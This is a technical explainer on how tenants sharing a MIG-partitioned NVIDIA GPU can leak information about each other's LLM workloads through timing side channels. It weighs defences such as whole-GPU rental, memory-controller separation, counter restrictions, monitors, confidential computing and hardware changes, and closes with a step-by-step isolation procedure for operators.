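Suppose a company runs a legal assistant on an 8-billion-parameter model in one instance of a rented H100, and strangers rent the other instances. Another tenant could probably recognise the model if it is public, see when the service is busy, and estimate the lengths of answers when requests arrive one at a time. No published experiment suggests that the tenant could read the prompts.

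That is weak protection for legal advice. Researchers have kept finding new channels across MIG since 2023, and nobody has published a test of whether Hopper instances still share a TLB, the structure SPARLEAK used to recover answers on an undivided GPU. The company can't inspect its neighbours' programs. It also might never discover a leak, because the attacker only times operations in the attacker's own instance and leaves nothing in the company's logs.

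The company should rent a whole GPU for these prompts, ideally in confidential mode, rather than share one with strangers. Other tenants may still share the server's memory, but a model that fits on the GPU sends little data to the host, so the known host-memory attack would detect little.

If the same company used the model to write product descriptions for a public website, it could reasonably use an instance on a GPU shared with strangers. The text will be published anyway, and a neighbour would gain almost nothing from learning its length. The company would only need to keep passwords and encryption keys out of that instance.

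## Reducing the leaks and what each measure costs

Renting a whole GPU is the simplest protection and usually the most expensive. Operators, tenants and chip designers have cheaper options, but researchers have tested only a few of them against the channels that cross MIG partitions, and they rarely measured the full cost.

### Separate GPUs, memory controllers and servers

If each GPU has only one tenant, no neighbour can use its TLB, memory barriers, access counters, PCIe link or power limit to spy. But this leaves hardware idle, and a customer whose work would fit into the smallest instance of an H100 has to pay for about seven times as much computing power as it needs.

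Tenants on separate GPUs can still affect each other through other parts of the server. They may share a memory controller, and Song and colleagues list an earlier attack that detects congestion in a PCIe switch. Tenants on separate Grace Hopper modules might also delay each other through a shared driver, though no one has tested this. Giving each tenant a whole server closes all these routes, but a customer who needs one GPU may then have to pay for eight.

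Placing tenants on separate memory controllers is a less demanding way to close the host-memory channel. In the test described earlier, it almost eliminated the victim's effect on the attacker's reads. The researchers did not measure the overhead, which includes slower access for any GPU whose data lie behind a distant controller. Separating tenants this way also limits how many a server can hold. Their test server had six GPUs but only two sockets, so it could keep only two tenants apart if each socket counts as one controller.

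The operator also has to control where each tenant's host memory is allocated. Otherwise an attacker could request memory behind the victim's controller and undo the separation.

Switching off the IOMMU removed the signal on the researchers' workstation too, but an operator shouldn't use this as a defence. The IOMMU restricts each GPU to the host memory it has permission to use. Without it, a tenant might get direct access to another tenant's data instead of only a timing leak.

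### Settings an operator can change

Operators can restrict profiling counters, PCIe traffic counters and power readings to administrators. This would stop the published attack that used PCIe traffic to identify language models. The restriction doesn't slow customers' programs, but it takes away tools customers use to tune them. It also has no effect on attackers who time their own work, as the memory-barrier, page-migration and host-memory attacks do.

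On Grace Hopper, an operator should be able to block both published page-migration channels by choosing the CDMM memory mode, provided the installed driver supports MIG in that mode. This does not slow programs that copy their data into GPU memory, but programs that repeatedly read CPU memory could slow down considerably, because their frequently used pages would stay in CPU memory, across the link from the GPU.

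Giving each tenant a virtual machine with its own driver isn't possible on Grace Hopper. On other servers, Nazaraliyev and colleagues expect this to reduce the delays tenants cause each other, but the MIGraine attack suggests it won't close every leak.

Virtual machines could also help interrupt slow leaks. According to *OrigaMIG* (2026), a study of where to place virtual machines, an operator can move a running one to another GPU that has a free instance of the same size. Moving tenants every day would interrupt a theft of model weights that takes months, but it would not protect an encryption key, which leaks in under a second.

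Limiting traffic reduces contention but doesn't remove it. *Predictable LLM Serving on GPU Clusters* (Darzi, Bharadwaj and Balija, 2025) tested a controller that resizes MIG instances, moves tenants away from busy hardware and limits how fast neighbouring tenants can read from disk. The 99th-percentile latency fell from 20.0 to 16.5 milliseconds, and throughput fell by 3%. Each change to the MIG layout took about 18 seconds.

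The researchers measured performance, not leakage, so their results provide little evidence about whether a spy would fail. A disk limit would not affect a neighbour copying data from its own CPU memory, and a tenant moved to another instance on the same GPU would still use the same PCIe link. An operator also can't infer anything about delays of a few nanoseconds from an improvement of a few milliseconds.

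### What cloud providers sell

A customer's choice of separation depends on the provider, and the products on sale vary widely:

- Google's documentation, as described earlier, advises against GPU time-sharing between sandboxed groups of containers.
- Darzi and colleagues rented machines with eight A100s each from Amazon Web Services and changed the MIG layout from inside. The instances there divided the renters' own work rather than separating them from other customers.
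- Microsoft Azure sells virtual machines with a third of an A10, the configuration that Jin, Guo and Zhang copied for their attack.
- Puzl Cloud, a smaller provider, placed three separate accounts in MIG instances on one A100.
- Azure and Google Cloud offered H100s in confidential mode, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). NVIDIA's current confidential modes assign whole GPUs.

Providers change these offers. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues had found no provider that used vGPU to share a GPU between customers, but Azure's A10 machines do this. Customers can also tell little from a product's name about who else is on the hardware. They should ask the provider to state in writing whether other customers can use the same GPU, GPU instance or server, and whether it will notify them if that changes.

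### Why performance counters rarely reveal a spy

An operator could try to detect contention and respond only when necessary, instead of preventing it. *GPUGuard* (2019) does this for programs that run side by side on an undivided GPU. It uses a decision tree, a simple classifier, to recognise suspicious contention and then separates the programs involved.

GPUGuard detected every attack in its tests and raised a false alarm in 8.5% of harmless cases. Programs ran 8% to 23% slower while the separation was active and at full speed otherwise. If false alarms kept it active 8.5% of the time, the average slowdown would be 0.7% to 2%.

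This approach doesn't transfer well to MIG. GPUGuard relies on performance counters, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues point out that MIG separates those counters by instance. A detector in the victim's instance therefore measures mostly the victim's own activity, while the spy's reads are counted in the spy's instance.

Memory barriers are a partial exception, because a profiler in one instance recorded barriers from another. Such a profiler could expose a program that sends data by issuing barriers, although any neighbour that launches many kernels would look similar. It would not expose a spy, which only needs to read memory, because reads don't show up in another instance's counters.

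*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) detects tampering by comparing a kernel's counter readings with a recording of a trusted run. In tests on two GPUs, it detected attacks such as buffer overflows and Rowhammer, in the best cases with no misses or false alarms. But it would not flag a spy who times their own reads, because this doesn't change what the victim's kernels do.

ShadowScope's software version is also limited to profiling kernels in its own context. A proposed hardware version avoids the slow sampling of today's counters and adds 4.6% to running time on average. Like the software version, it checks whether a kernel ran correctly but does not check whether someone timed it.

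An operator could in principle collect counters from every instance and look for an instance whose activity follows another's. Nazaraliyev and colleagues suggest host-level monitoring but did not build it. The operator would have to keep the readings private, because a spy could also use them to observe a tenant.

### A monitor for the shared TLB

Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem of divided counters by detecting contention the way the attack's receiver does. Their monitor runs in an instance that no tenant uses and times its own reads to see whether anyone is evicting translations from the shared TLB's victim buffers. Ordinary programs rarely do this after loading. If the monitor records too many misses in a short period, it floods both buffers with evictions for a while. The receiver's reads are then always slow, so it can't tell a 0 from a 1.

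The researchers' prototype disrupted the covert channel in testing. A neighbour's training job took about 79 minutes whether or not the prototype was running. The main drawback is that the prototype occupies an instance, which takes up about a seventh of an A100's computing power or a quarter of an A30's. Constant monitoring also uses electricity.

The researchers tested the monitor only against their own covert channel. The framework-recognition attack works while a victim is loading, when harmless programs also use the shared TLB, so an operator might have to choose between missed attacks and frequent false alarms. A sender could also try to stay below the detection threshold by transmitting slowly. At one bit per second, it would still leak a 256-bit key in just over four minutes.

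No one has published an equivalent monitor for memory barriers. It would be harder to build, since ordinary programs on Hopper cause barriers all the time.

### What confidential computing adds

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) examines how the H100 hides a customer's data from the machine's operator. The host can't reach a protected region that can cover about 90% of the GPU's memory. Encrypted data enter and leave this region through a buffer outside it. The hardware clears the GPU's memory before another virtual machine receives it.

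Before sending any secret data to the GPU, the customer can also check that it is genuine and in confidential mode by requesting a signed report on its identity, firmware and security settings. This check is called attestation.

According to *Confidential LLM Inference*, the main slowdowns come from encrypting transfers between the CPU and GPU and from an added delay on each kernel launch. A model that stays in GPU memory transfers little data, so it should avoid most of the encryption slowdown.

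Encryption doesn't hide timing because the GPU has to decrypt data before it can compute on it. The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory, and even if it did, a program would still need the same address translations and launch the same kernels. An observer can also see the size and arrival time of encrypted messages.

Hunt, Jia and colleagues (2020) showed in *Telekine* that the timing of GPU kernels can reveal information about encrypted photographs. They ran an image-recognition model on an AMD GPU and recorded only when each kernel finished, which the host's software can observe. A classifier used those times to distinguish two categories of photograph with 78% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The attack was much weaker in preliminary tests on NVIDIA GPUs.

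Confidential mode is therefore a useful addition to a whole GPU, but it can't replace one.

### Sending work to the GPU on a fixed schedule

Telekine, which Hunt and colleagues built in response, prevents the timing of commands from leaking information. The application runs on the customer's own computer, and Telekine converts all of its GPU requests into kernel launches and fixed-size data transfers. It sends these on a fixed schedule, for example 16 launches every 3 milliseconds and 4 MB in each direction every 6 milliseconds. When the application has nothing to send, Telekine sends dummy commands, so the pattern visible to the host does not depend on the data.

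The table gives the cost compared with a GPU attached directly to the customer's computer.

| Work | Slowdown under Telekine |
| --- | --- |
| Training image-recognition models | 10–22% |
| Image recognition in batches of 64 | 0–8% |
| Graph algorithms on one or two GPUs | 18–41% |

A tenant can't use Telekine unchanged to defend against a MIG neighbour. Hunt and colleagues designed it to defeat a malicious host and assumed that tenants sharing a GPU could not spy on each other. In their design, the GPU discards dummy launches without running them. If discarded launches cause no memory barriers, a neighbour on Hopper would detect only the real launches. A version for MIG would need dummy kernels that affect neighbours the same way real kernels do.

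Some language models would also need a faster schedule than the one in the example above, which allows about 5,300 launches per second. GPT-Neo 1.3B averaged more than 6,000 in the memory-barrier experiments.

Telekine leaves a job's total running time visible unless the customer pads it. Hunt and colleagues found that total time revealed little about a photograph, but for a language model, it reveals the answer's length. Padding short answers to hide their length adds a lot of overhead, as explained earlier.

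### Longer kernels, added noise and larger batches

Gu and colleagues suggest two defences against the memory-barrier attack that tenants could apply themselves, but they tested neither. One is to merge an application's many short kernels into fewer long ones. This gives a spy fewer launches to detect, and developers sometimes do it anyway to make programs faster. Merging kernels takes considerable engineering effort, especially when an application depends on NVIDIA's closed libraries, which use short kernels. It might also leave one launch per output token, which would make counting tokens easier if a spy could detect each launch.

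A tenant could also add noise by renting a second instance and using it to issue barriers at random. The tenant would have to pay for at least one more instance, and the benefit may be small, since noise from two busy neighbours only halved the covert channel's capacity.

A constant stream of barriers might hide launches better, since the delay stopped growing once enough threads were issuing barriers. But protecting one tenant this way would slow some reads in every other instance by about 3%. If the tenant added the barriers to the application itself, they would slow the application's own memory accesses far more.

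Larger batches keep a spy from matching answer lengths to prompts. They often have no downside for a busy service because they also make better use of the GPU. A service with few users, however, has to hold early requests until a batch fills, which delays its answers.

Batching can make a leak worse when the inputs in a batch are alike. Hunt and colleagues tried to identify which of four categories a photograph belonged to, a task where random guessing would be right 25% of the time. They were right 42% of the time with single photographs and 65% with batches of 32 from one category. When only 40% of a batch came from the main category, accuracy fell to 33%. A batch of unrelated prompts therefore protects its users better than a batch of similar ones.

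### Hiding how much host memory a program uses

Song and colleagues tested footprint flattening as a defence against their host-memory channel. The victim spreads its traffic over a fixed amount of host memory, even when its real work needs less. The attacker then tries to tell a small workload from a large one.

Without padding, the attacker's balanced accuracy was 96%. It fell to 70% when the victim padded its traffic to 64 MB and to 47%, no better than guessing, at 256 MB. The researchers retrained the attacker's detector with the defence active, so this result is much stronger than a test against an unprepared attacker. But they ran only about 33 trials per condition, so they could have missed a small remaining advantage.

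The victim has to keep 256 MB of host memory in use, and accessing it takes up bandwidth. Song and colleagues did not measure how much this would slow a real service.

The padding hides how much memory the traffic covers, but not when the traffic starts and stops. The attack on answer length depends on that timing. To stop it, a service would have to keep up the same traffic between requests, at the same rate, because faster traffic also causes longer delays once it covers enough memory. A service that moves model weights between the CPU and GPU would probably save money by renting a GPU with enough memory to hold the model instead.

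### What chip designers could change

Designers can remove the cause of a leak instead of hiding its signal. Zhang and colleagues propose dividing the last-level TLB between instances, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues propose the same for the access counters. Neither group could test a change to NVIDIA's hardware, so the costs in the table are estimates based on the sizes researchers measured.

| Change | Channel it should close | Likely cost | What it leaves open |
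| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A separate part of the last-level TLB for each instance | Shared TLB | One-seventh of the A100's TLB covers 18 GB with 2 MB pages, but only about 0.6 GB with 64 KB pages | Sharing within one instance |
| A separate set of access counters for each instance | Displaced counters | Each instance can track 64 MB of CPU memory at a time instead of sharing 512 MB | Delays in the shared driver |
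| Barriers that stop at the instance's boundary | Memory barriers | Probably little, since programs would have less to wait for | The cache flush when a context ends |
| Fixed time slots on the PCIe link | PCIe contention | With seven equal shares, a tenant working alone gets a seventh of the link | Host memory |

Dividing the TLB looks worthwhile for most compute programs. An instance on a 40 GB A100 with a seventh of the SMs has about 5 GB of memory, well within the 18 GB that its share of the TLB would cover. The access counters would also be easy to divide, because the hardware already arranges them in eight sets and MIG creates at most seven instances, but programs that use a lot of CPU memory would then benefit less from page migration.

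Randomising how the TLB assigns pages to sets would be a weaker alternative. Attackers would find it harder to identify pages that collide, but a program could still force evictions by using more pages than the TLB holds. With 64 KB pages, that takes about 4 GB of memory, which many instances have.

Narrower barriers seem feasible, at least for kernel launches, because launches on Ampere GPUs have no detectable effect on other instances. None of these changes would help an operator whose existing chips lack them.

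### A decision procedure for operators

1. Group tenants by trust. Teams that can already see each other's work can share a GPU through MIG, apart from the programs in step 2.
2. Look for programs with short, valuable secrets, such as signing keys or confidential prompts, and for untrusted code that has no network access. Give each of them a whole GPU.
3. Check how much those programs write to host memory. If one steadily sends about a gigabyte per second or more, put it on its own memory controller or server.
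4. Ask the remaining customers whether a stranger may learn which model they run, when it is busy and how long its answers are. Anyone who objects also needs a whole GPU.
5. Give each of the others a separate GPU instance. Don't place strangers in compute instances of the same GPU instance, and don't let them take turns on one.
6. Restrict profiling counters, PCIe traffic counters and power readings. On Grace Hopper, turn off page migration if the driver allows this together with MIG.
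7. On an A100 or A30, decide whether the TLB monitor is worth an instance. Hopper has no tested defence against the memory-barrier attack short of a separate GPU, so don't offer its instances to customers who need to hide their launch patterns.
8. Run the published tests on your own machines. Zhang, Gu and Nazaraliyev's teams have all released code. First check that each test can find a leak on hardware known to have it.
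9. Tell customers what they share, including the driver and host memory, so that they can repeat step 4 for themselves.

A new GPU generation needs a new assessment, even if the vendor promises better isolation. Kernel launches didn't reveal anything across instances on Ampere, but they do on Hopper. A driver update may also need one, because it can change the default memory mode on Grace Hopper or make MIG available in a mode that lacked it.

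Operators should also repeat the procedure when they change how virtual machines share instances, when a customer starts keeping model weights in CPU memory, or when researchers publish an attack on a resource that tenants share. The full MIGraine paper is an obvious reason to repeat it, particularly for operators who rely on separate virtual machines. If NVIDIA releases confidential MIG, operators should run the existing attacks against it before moving customers from whole GPUs to confidential instances.
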